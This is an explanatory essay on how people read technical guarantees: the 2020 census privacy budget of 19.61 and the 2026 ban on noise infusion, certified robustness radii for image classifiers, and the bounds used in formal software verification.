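The 2020 US census is the best-documented case of a public body choosing an epsilon, publishing it and having to defend it. The Census Bureau publishes population figures for areas as small as a city block, and states use them to draw voting districts. A federal law, Title 13, forbids the Bureau to release data that identify anyone. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau protected identities mainly by data swapping, exchanging some households' records between small areas before making the tables. It kept the proportion of swapped households secret.

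### The attack on the 2010 tables

Between 2016 and 2018, the Bureau attacked its own 2010 publications. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert panel's review, describes the steps.

1. The Bureau reconstructed individual records from the tables. Suppose one table shows a man and a woman in a block, another gives their ages as 30 and 62, and a third shows one woman over 60. Together they reveal a 62-year-old woman and a 30-year-old man, though no single table lists either person. A computer can do the same with many tables and many blocks.
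2. It matched these records by age, sex and block with commercial data that included names and addresses. Each match attached a name to a reconstructed race and ethnicity.
3. It checked the matches against the confidential census responses, and estimated that an attacker could correctly identify the race and ethnicity of 17% of the population, or about 52 million people.

The figure rose to 58% when the Bureau imitated a better-informed attacker by using its own census file instead of the commercial data.

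An outsider could not carry out the third step, and so could not tell which matches were right. Bureau executives initially made this point too and said that the experiment did not reveal a major risk to the public, but they also cited the experiment as a strong reason to abandon swapping. Nobody outside the Bureau is known to have re-identified anyone from the swapped tables. The Bureau had not released a full account of its method when the panel reported in 2023, so critics could not examine it properly.

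A match rate also has to be compared with the rate that guessing would achieve. If every resident of a block is white, anyone can tell a resident's race from the block's table without reconstructing anything. The law doesn't define "identify", so it is unclear whether that would count as a disclosure. The experiment is good evidence that the tables contained much more information about individuals than they appeared to, but weaker evidence that anyone was likely to be harmed.

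The Census Bureau chose differential privacy as the replacement. In a later brief, it explained that older methods were not designed to resist reconstruction, and that differential privacy could track how risk accumulated over successive releases. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that, of the options that stopped the attack, differential privacy also kept the statistics most useful.

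### How the budget reached 19.61

In October 2019 the Bureau ran the new system on the 2010 data and published the results so that users could compare them with the original tables. The budget was 4 for tables about people and 2 for tables about housing. Users found large differences, and the Bureau raised the budget after repeated complaints. In the final redistricting data, released in August 2021, it was about 17 for people and 2.5 for housing, for a total of 19.61. With the original budget, one person's data could change a result's probability by a factor of at most about 400. With the final budget, the limit was about 330 million.

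The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior officials, was responsible for the decision. Its accuracy target was that in any area of more than 500 people, the published share of the largest demographic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the collected value 95% of the time. This target came from the Voting Rights Act, under which mapmakers need to know whether a minority group forms a majority in a district. The National Academies describe no equivalent target for risk, such as a limit on the proportion of people an attacker could identify. The Bureau could therefore show that a budget was too small for redistricting, but it had no agreed test for whether a budget was too large.

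Privacy still had some influence. The Bureau had planned to keep each block's population exact, as it had under swapping, but dropped the plan because exact counts weaken the guarantee. It kept exact figures only for state populations and for each block's housing units and group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. State demographers asked it to keep more counts exact, and it declined. The panel thought the Bureau had, if anything, put confidentiality too far ahead of usefulness.

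The Bureau divided the budget among tables and among geographic levels, from the nation down to the block, so each count received only a small part. Laplace noise illustrates the effect, although the final system used Gaussian noise to avoid extreme errors. If a single count received the whole budget of 19.61, its typical error would be 0.05 people, which would nearly always round to zero. If it received 1% of the budget, the typical error would be 5 people, and some blocks have fewer than ten residents. A total budget can therefore be too large to guarantee much privacy and still leave noticeable errors in the counts for small areas.

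The epsilon of 19.61 covered only part of the 2020 census. When the Bureau released more detailed tables in 2023, the combined budget reached 53. The Bureau never set a limit for all the 2020 products together.

### What each side took the number to mean

Demographers treated epsilon mainly as a control for accuracy and judged it by the tables it produced. In those tables, some blocks had residents but only vacant housing, and some had fewer than one person per household. In early tests, errors were especially large for towns, reservations and other places that cut across the Bureau's hierarchy of areas. According to the National Academies, users did not know how to interpret the allocation of the privacy budget "except in the most general sense".

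A larger epsilon reduced many of these errors but could not fix all of them. A committee of state demographers traced the implausible results to the system's design, which processed people and housing separately. Users also compared against the original 2010 tables, which already contained errors from swapping that they could not correct, so some of the differences they found came from the old method.

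Privacy specialists could read an epsilon of 19.61 as a worst-case limit so high that it ruled out almost nothing. The panel said the Bureau had raised the budget to levels "previously believed to be disclosive". Judson and Feigenbaum objected that the Bureau presented a social choice as mathematics.

The Bureau's best reply was that the system protected against actual attacks better than its epsilon implied. Its researchers John Abowd and Michael Hawes reported that a reconstruction attack on the new system confirmed fewer matches than one on swapped data, though still not a negligible number. The panel could not assess this result either, because the details were unpublished. Desfontaines defends the choice on similar grounds, saying the Bureau picked its parameters to get the most useful data at an acceptable level of protection, not to offer a rock-solid guarantee. If so, the epsilon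 of 19.61 was a negotiated compromise, and the evidence of safety has to come from something other than that number.

The dispute also reached the courts. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the new system but eventually dropped the case, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), and states drew their maps with the noisy data. In another suit, brought by the Fair Lines America Foundation, Abowd explained the system under oath and defended the Bureau's redactions to 988 pages of records (*Declaration of John M. Abowd*, 2021). America First Legal, a group co-founded by the presidential adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the release of new census results. A court ruled that it had sued too late, but the group has refiled, and its case still challenges another of the Bureau's statistical techniques.

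### The order of June 2026

The Census Bureau had planned to keep using noise with a formal privacy guarantee in the 2030 census. It chose this method in 2025 after comparing ten ways to protect block populations, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. That page now has a notice that its information is out of date.

The reason is the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June. It covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release, and it sorts methods into three categories. The order makes coarsening, such as rounding or grouping, the preferred method, allows suppression (withholding values) as a last resort, and forbids noise infusion, which it defines as "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries".

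The order does not mention epsilon or differential privacy. The policy prohibits a system with an epsilon of 0.1 and one with an epsilon of 100 equally, even though the first adds a thousand times as much Laplace noise. The order also does not relax the legal duty of confidentiality. It names accurate and objective information as a primary objective, but Quinterno (2026) points out in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that it gives no reason for the change.

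Officials gave reasons afterwards. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders, taking questions at a statistics conference in August, said noise changes published figures in ways that are difficult to explain to users. The officials offered anecdotes but no research to support this.

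The Bureau reads the ban as also covering swapping and most uses of synthetic data. But Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that probabilistic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, remains available for some products outside the 2030 census. The distinction between noise and coarsening therefore depends on more than whether a method is random.

Most data users who responded publicly opposed the order, including some who had disliked the 2020 system. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) argues that rounding is often less accurate than modern methods, so the ban may not deliver accuracy. Abowd, by then a former chief scientist, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The Census Bureau's *Understanding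 the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls the order a positive shift but concedes that it can reduce detail for small areas and groups.

### What has happened since

In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the latest one-year figures from the American Community Survey, its main annual survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, attributed the delay to the order. The figures came out on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost detail.

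This is mildly reassuring, but most of these figures cover places with at least 65,000 residents, where confidentiality is easiest to protect. The five-year figures, which cover every town, will be a harder test. They normally appear in December, but the Census Bureau (2026) announced on 4 December that it was working towards a release in January 2027. Only one of the five years in that release falls under the new policy, and the edition for 2029 will be the first to comply fully.

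Accounts of the August conference conflict on what will be lost. Hart reports that the Bureau is not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), relying on attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed the loss of entire datasets. Hart and the officials may have meant different things, since a product can continue after losing many of its tables. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Employment statistics will keep some noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their agreements to supply data.

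### Did epsilon cause the backlash?

Some evidence suggests that the guarantee lost public support because people could not understand an epsilon of 19.61. Officials cited difficulty of explanation as a reason for the ban, and the National Academies had already found that users lacked "an understandable metric" for the extra risk at higher values of epsilon. Without one, a town that disliked the errors in its figures could not judge how much privacy protection they provided.

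But the officials were describing the difficulty of explaining noise, not epsilon. People can ask why a block has residents but no occupied homes without understanding epsilon. The complaints also began when epsilon was 6, and users acknowledged improvements as it rose. If its meaning had been their main concern, the rise to 19.61 should have worried them more.

Swapping offers a rough comparison. It had no published epsilon, and the Bureau used it for three censuses without a similar backlash. In an analysis the panel quotes, Kenny and colleagues (2023) found the new system about as accurate as swapping, although errors could be relatively large in places with few people. Swapping left each area's population unchanged, and its errors were hidden elsewhere in the tables. The new system altered the population counts themselves, and the Bureau said so publicly. Desfontaines likewise thinks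 the errors caused anger because they had become impossible to ignore.

The ban also covers swapping, but this supports the explanation less than it seems to. Desfontaines wonders whether the drafters only wanted to stop Bureau scientists from using similar techniques under another name. If so, their target was differential privacy, and banning swapping was a side effect.

Visible noise does not always meet the same objection. The Wikipedia analysts described earlier accepted it readily, and the Bureau had used noise for years in its local business statistics. A census is different because people expect an exact count and political power depends on it.

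Politics may matter more than either explanation. Experts told Talking Points Memo that the order served political aims, which officials deny. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked plans that use the order to justify dropping questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. If the order's purpose was political, a clearer privacy parameter would not have prevented the ban.

The harm from epsilon was probably less direct. Hart argues that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as technical when it was a decision about acceptable risk. Hawes, who chaired the conference session, agreed that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". Once the Bureau accepts that, it can't easily deny political appointees a say. The appointees could have set a limit on risk or a target for accuracy and left the method to the statisticians, as several people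 in the audience argued. Instead they banned the method, which they could do without deciding what any value of epsilon means.

The visible errors therefore explain the demographers' opposition better than the obscure parameter does, but the Bureau couldn't answer the demographers convincingly because the parameter was hard to interpret. Coarsening is only partly easier to interpret. Anyone can see that a table gives ages in ten-year bands, but not what an attacker could still work out by combining that table with others. Hart lists how to assess that risk among the questions the Bureau has yet to answer, now that it can no longer use formal privacy accounting.

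## What does a certified robustness radius promise, and who uses it?

The best-known guarantee for image classifiers is the robustness radius, which researchers usually call a certified radius. It looks easier to interpret than epsilon because it is a distance.

Researchers developed certified radii in response to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a classifier fail. In a famous case, noise too faint for people to notice changed a classifier's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". Attackers later broke many of the defences that developers proposed. A certificate instead proves that no alteration up to a stated size can change the answer.

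Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call r a radius of a classifier f at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

Here d is the distance between two inputs, usually given by a norm. A computer stores a colour photograph as a long list of red, green and blue values, each with 256 possible levels. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. Four norms are common.

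- L0 is the number of values that change.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest picture that gets a different answer. The actual distance may be much larger, just as a system may leak much less than its epsilon allows.

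### How noise produces a radius

Randomised smoothing, one of the main ways to obtain a certificate, grew out of differential privacy. An early version, PixelDP, used the same mathematics to limit the influence of a small change to a picture instead of one person's data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved how large a radius the method can justify.

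1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in each copy.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on the copies and count its answers as votes. The winning class becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer.
4. If p is above one half, report the L2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise, abstain.

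Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies "panda". Allowing for sampling error, p is at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof bounds how far an attacker can lower the probability of the winning answer by altering the picture. An alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the copies that get a different answer lie on the side the attacker moves the cloud towards, and an alteration of size s lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). In the example, an alteration of 0.5 can lower it from 99% to 91%, but no further. An alteration of 1.16 can lower it to 50%, where another class may win.

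The certificate has a second parameter, α, the maximum chance that the radius is wrong because the random votes were unusually favourable. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.001, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses that value. At this setting, certifying 1,000 pictures may produce up to one false certificate on average, and nobody can tell which from the radii.

The radius also depends on how much computation the developer uses. Even if all copies get the same answer, the largest radius the developer can certify at σ = 0.5 is 1.9 with 100,000 copies and 1.6 with 10,000. A developer can therefore raise a reported radius without changing the classifier, much as better accounting can lower a reported epsilon.

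Lipschitz networks don't use random votes. Their designers limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, and multiplying these limits gives a bound L, the Lipschitz constant, for the whole network. If the winning class's score exceeds the next highest by m, the certified L2 radius is m/(√2 · L). When m and L are both 1, the radius is about 0.71. Brau and colleagues point out that this takes a single run of the network and involves no α. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results against L2 changes.

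A third approach analyses an existing network exactly, but the computation quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Faster versions settle for cautious approximations.

### What the radius allows in pixels

A standard test photograph has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. The table shows how far, in levels out of 255, someone could alter such a photograph within a given L2 radius.

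| L2 radius | Change to one value | Change to each of 100 values | Change to each of 10,000 values | Change to all 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 (half the range) | 13 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| 1.16 | 255 (the full range) | 30 | 3.0 | 0.76 |
| 3.0 | 255 (the full range) | 77 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a large change to one colour of one pixel, or a change of a third of a level to every colour of every pixel, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Brightening the whole photograph by a single level, which nobody would notice, is an L2 change of 1.52, more than the radius of 1.16 in the panda example.

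What a radius means also depends on the size of the picture. In a 32 by 32 pixel picture, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by 2.3 levels, seven times as much as in the larger photograph. Cohen and colleagues partly answer this point by noting that larger pictures remain recognisable under heavier noise, so developers can use a larger σ and certify larger radii.

Certificates in different norms are often impossible to rank. For the larger photograph, an L∞ radius of one level covers the uniform brightening but not a change of two levels to a single value. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers the single-value change but not the brightening.

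### How many pictures get a certificate?

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. The table combines results from four papers. The figure for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). The figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels), come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which ran the method on a small embedded computer. The figures for CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind, come from *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which used plain Gaussian smoothing as a baseline. The ImageNet figures are the original ones from 2019.

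| Test pictures | Norm | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 | 1.25 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 0.5 | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 3.0 | 76% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | L2 | 0.3 | 39% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | L2 | 0.5 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | L2 | 0.7 | 12% |
| ImageNet (2019) | L2 | 0.5 | 49% |
| ImageNet (2019) | L2 | 1.0 | 37% |
| ImageNet (2019) | L2 | 3.0 | 12% |

Results have improved since 2019. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters. At an L2 radius of 1, these networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks, and accuracy was still rising with network size.

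The rows for small photographs use different norms, and a reader who ignored this could badly misread them. Certified accuracy is 76% at an L1 radius of 3.0 and 12% at an L2 radius of 0.7. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in such a picture, the L1 radius allows each value to change by only a quarter of a level, while the L2 radius allows more than three levels. For alterations that affect the whole picture, the smaller radius is the much stronger guarantee, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

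Certifying larger radii also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 used a σ of 0.25 and labelled 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 44% for the one that did best at a radius of 3.0, which used a σ of 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* finds that no single noise level works well for both small and large radii, and gets better results by letting the level vary. For an operator whose pictures rarely come from attackers, the harm from the extra mistakes may outweigh the benefit of a larger radius.

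### Why a larger radius can be worse

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "panda" is stable at any radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but calculating it requires the correct labels, and an operator who receives a new picture has only the classifier's answer and its radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that adversarial examples can have certificates too. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign by an L2 distance of 3, and the classifier answers "speed limit" with a certified radius of 1.16. The certificate is valid. It proves that no alteration smaller than 1.16 changed the answer, because an original photograph that close would have received the same answer. It doesn't rule out a larger alteration. The guarantee therefore helps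 an operator only if they have some reason to think attackers will stay within the radius.

A certified radius can be too large even when the classifier's original answer is right. The proof requires the answer to stay the same throughout the radius, but a large enough radius includes some pictures that really do show something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such pictures among handwritten digits. Their main target was a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. At that radius, an attacker can turn any black pixel 40% grey and any white pixel 60% grey.

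A program made 100 of the pictures. For each one, it took a digit, searched for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and made the first as much like the second as the radius permitted. One of the researchers made another 50 by altering digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits.

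At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier mostly kept its original answers, as the theorem required. It agreed with the labellers on 63% of the program's pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. The 87% figure was mathematically correct, but it measured agreement with labels that no longer described the pictures.

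Other classifiers in the study had the same problem. When alterations at a radius of 0.3 changed people's answers to a picture, a classifier with no defence gave the new answer 33% of the time, and one trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did.

Handwritten digits are a special case because they are simple enough for researchers to achieve very large radii. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an L2 change of 19. This is far larger than the radii in the table, so there is little risk that current certificates for photographs cover such a change, though a small object could disappear at a shorter distance. Random noise with the same L2 size is invisible, so no single L2 radius around that photograph can include the noise and exclude the pineapple.

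The usual norms also treat many other harmless changes as large. Shifting or rotating a photograph slightly changes nearly every pixel value, and may put the new version far outside any radius that researchers can certify. Cullen and colleagues warn that an operator who relies on the certificate may leave the system open to such attacks.

A different measure of distance might fit human vision better. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) certified a classifier in a distance called LPIPS, which compares how a fixed neural network responds to two pictures and matches people's judgements of similarity more closely. But an LPIPS radius is even harder to interpret, because nobody can convert it into levels or pixels without running the network. Users would need to see examples of pictures at that distance.

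### Certificates that rounding makes false

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In a second paper, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022), Voráček and Hein showed how this affects smoothing, using a one-line classifier that checks whether a number could be the rounded result of adding noise to 210/255. Given noisy copies of 210/255, the classifier nearly always outputs yes, so smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around that point. But the smoothed classifier outputs no at zero, which is only 0.82 away, so the certificate is false, and taking more samples would not fix it.

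They extended the trick to photographs and showed that a classifier could have a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at an L2 radius of 3, even though every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test pictures in advance could combine this classifier with an ordinary one to pass an official inspection, much as carmakers once cheated on emissions tests.

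In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unmodified classifiers by searching for alterations just inside the certified radius that would change the classifier's answer. The margin was sometimes as small as the thirteenth decimal place. When they measured the alterations with ordinary software, the attacks succeeded on up to 15% of the images of digits they tried on a neural network and up to 23% on a simpler linear classifier. When they measured more strictly, success rates fell but stayed above zero.

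For an honest developer, these rounding errors probably matter less than the choice of norm. On the ordinary classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested, corrected smoothing gave almost the same radii as the usual method and needed hardly any extra computation. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible rounding error at each step. They warn against just subtracting a small safety margin from the radius, because the error depends on the data and the model, and they still found attacks after subtracting 0.1. A user who sees only a reported radius cannot tell whether the developer's software handled rounding correctly.

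### The case for certifying anyway

Some researchers who work on certificates have asked whether the effort is worthwhile. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) answer yes in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where ℓp stands for the family of norms that includes L1, L2 and L∞. They treat robustness within small distances as a minimum requirement. They argue that if faint noise can change a classifier's answer, the classifier is relying on features that mean nothing to people and shouldn't be trusted where security matters, even if attackers have other options.

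Their second argument is that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". One could train another network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Simple distances at least allow a proof. Researchers have also adapted the same techniques to other changes, such as rotating a picture by up to a given angle. A limit in degrees would be much easier to interpret than an L2 radius, but it would not cover noise.

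They also prove that if certified accuracy is 60% at some radius, no attacker who stays within that radius can push the classifier's accuracy below 60% on similar data, though a figure from a finite test set is an estimate. The theorem requires that no alteration within the radius changes what a picture shows, and that pictures of different classes are at least two radii apart. The altered digits violate the first condition at an L∞ radius of 0.4. The theorem is therefore more useful for small radii, where that condition is plausible, than for the large ones that look most impressive.

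Cullen and colleagues accept most of this mathematics but doubt that it makes deployed systems safer. They argue that certificates may currently be closer to "security theater" than to security, because the word "guarantee" suggests protection against attacks in general. An organisation that believes it has such protection might neglect other precautions. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where not to search for adversarial examples, which can make an attack more efficient.

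They also object that a radius means little by itself. At a radius of 2, every other picture in a dataset might lie inside the certified region, or none might. A developer could address this by reporting how far apart typical pictures of different classes are. The radius would still be in unfamiliar units, but users could see whether it was a large or small fraction of that distance.

The two papers differ mainly about what users will believe. Mangal and colleagues explain what a careful user can conclude from a certificate, while Cullen and colleagues worry that careless users will expect too much protection from it. Neither paper tests how people interpret certificates. The worry is plausible because short descriptions of differential privacy led survey respondents to expect protection they might not have had. But a company's security staff may read a certificate more carefully than those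 respondents read the descriptions.

One use of the radius, screening incoming pictures, requires little interpretation. A system computes a certificate for each picture and rejects the picture, or sends it to a person, if the radius is below a fixed limit. The staff who handle the rejected pictures don't need to understand the radius, though somebody still has to set the limit. Smoothing was too slow for this in 2019, when certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card and a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. Lipschitz networks have largely removed this obstacle.

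### Do practitioners use certified radii?

Few people outside research seem to use certified robustness radii. Mangal and colleagues conceded in 2023 that certified defences were "not widely adopted" and that companies were willing to deploy classifiers they knew to be vulnerable. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues still described the research as at a low level of technical readiness.

One reason, interviews and surveys suggest, is that many practitioners know little about the attacks. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) summarise these studies in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Boenisch and colleagues found little awareness of security and privacy threats among 72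 participants, because functionality took priority. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that lack of exposure to the attacks and related tools was a major obstacle. Bieringer and colleagues found that people at small companies often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems.

Kakkad and colleagues then surveyed 12 professionals in security and machine learning. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not in machine learning, so the people who build classifiers may not be the people who worry about attacks on them. Eight participants had worked with neural networks. When asked which attack they thought was most typical, five chose poisoned training data and two chose altered inputs, the only kind of attack that a radius covers. About two thirds of the 12 expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy, which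 they rated as the most important technical factor.

The researchers recruited only 12 participants, through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network, so these proportions could easily be very different in the industry as a whole. The results also don't cover certified radii. But the earlier studies had similar findings, and a practitioner who has rarely thought about altered inputs is unlikely to have a view on whether a radius of 0.5 is enough.

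People who want to choose a radius have little to go on except research conventions. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), for example, reports results at 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255. The α of 0.001 is also a convention, since a public ranking of certified classifiers usually requires at least 99.9% confidence. Shared values make papers easier to compare, but a carmaker can't use them to work out how much an attacker could alter a camera's view of a road sign.

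The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but doesn't specify a radius or a norm. Voráček and Hein expect inspectors to start evaluating certified robustness as a result. Cullen and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations may be able to satisfy auditors just by recording their certificates. If so, companies could end up reporting radii that neither they nor their auditors can interpret, as has already happened with epsilon.

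There is much less evidence about how people understand radii than about how they understand epsilon. Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations, and cite the browsing history experiments on differential privacy as a precedent. They name no similar experiment on certified radii, and there may not be one. A simple test would be to show engineers two certificates in different norms, ask which protects better against a given alteration, and see whether they notice when neither covers it.

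## What do verification bounds cover, and can engineers read them?

A certified radius is hard to interpret because few people have an intuition for its units. Engineers who verify ordinary software usually state bounds in familiar units, such as steps, megabytes or feet. But these bounds only limit where a property holds, and the property can be much harder to understand than the number.

### Specification, model and proof

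To verify a system formally, engineers need three things.

- The specification states exactly what the system must or must not do, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory.
- The system model describes how the code and its surroundings behave, such as what each processor instruction does and what the operating system returns when a program opens a file.
- The proof shows that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification. A person or an AI model may write it, and a proof checker confirms each step.

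Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof that it does would be valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

The trusted computing base is what engineers call the parts they rely on without proof. It includes the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program needs (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*), but not the proof.

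Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines for the proof checker Rocq in Anthropic's library project. Nobody has to read those lines. The statements that people still have to check are much shorter, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

### Bounds on steps, size and situations

Bounded model checking limits the number of program steps it checks. A tool turns the first k steps of a program into one logical formula, which has a solution only if some run breaks the specification within those steps. If a solver finds a solution, the engineer gets the sequence of events that leads to the failure. If none exists, the program meets the specification for k steps, but it may still break it at step k + 1.

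For example, a program might keep a count in a single byte, which holds values up to 255, and add one at each step. A check of the first 100 steps finds no problem, although the count overflows at step 256. Every finite system has a depth beyond which further steps lead to no new states, so a check to that depth is a complete proof. But often engineers don't know the depth, or checking that far takes too much computation.

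Fonseca and colleagues report three bugs in Verdi, a verified system that keeps copies of data on several servers. The bugs appeared only when one server had fallen behind by about 200, about 2,500 and more than 500,000 requests, respectively. A check that followed only the first 100 requests would have missed all three. Anyone can understand a bound of 100 requests, but judging whether it is enough requires some idea of how many requests it might take for a fault to appear.

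A bound on input size, such as the 64 megabytes in Anthropic's proofs, limits the size of the file a program receives, not how long the program runs. A 64-megabyte file holds about 512 million bits, so the number of possible files has more than 150 million digits. Testing could never cover more than a negligible fraction of them.

A bound can also limit which situations a proof covers. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. One version uses 45 small neural networks. Each receives five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The network scores five possible instructions, which are "clear of conflict" (no alert) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

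Katz and colleagues verified several properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One of them, in words, is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards ours, the network does not answer "clear of conflict". In numbers, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when all of these conditions hold:

- the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away;
- its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
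- its heading differs from ours by at least 3.10 radians (177.6 degrees), so that it is flying almost exactly the opposite way;
- our speed is at least 980 feet per second and its speed is at least 960.

Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 of the 45 networks. Stated in words, the property sounds much broader than its numerical bounds. At these speeds, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at the same height they would meet in less than a second. The theorem does not cover the same two aircraft ten seconds earlier, when a turn would be far more useful.

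The heading condition also has a gap, because ACAS Xu measures headings from −180 to 180 degrees and the region includes an aircraft flying at 179 degrees but not its mirror image at −179. A network that advised turning the wrong way would still satisfy the property, since the only forbidden output is "clear of conflict". Every number has a familiar unit, but an engineer has to combine several of them to see how small the region is.

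### What can a reader conclude from the 123-library proofs?

Anthropic and Theorem based the library proofs on existing random-input tests. According to EconoTimes, they restated each test's expected result as a property of a compiled program, which rules out crashes, memory errors, and failed assertions (checks programmers write into the code). Rocq's kernel, the small core of the checker, confirmed the proofs.

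The work took a few weeks. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years, but that proof also showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger guarantee than never crashing.

An engineer might use one of these libraries to open pictures that strangers upload to her service. If the model of the machine is accurate, she can conclude that no file below the limit will crash the verified test program, even one designed by an attacker. This is a far stronger result than years of random testing could give her.

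She can't conclude that the library decodes pictures correctly, because a decoder that turned every picture black could meet a specification that only rules out crashes. She also has to check whether her service calls the same functions as the test program and whether it runs several threads at once, since the proofs assume a single thread and a fixed memory budget. If Claude had to patch the library before proving the property, she needs the patched version.

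Her server probably has a different kind of processor too. The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V and linked with musl, a small version of the standard C library. In a passage Leip quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and link them with glibc, a larger version.

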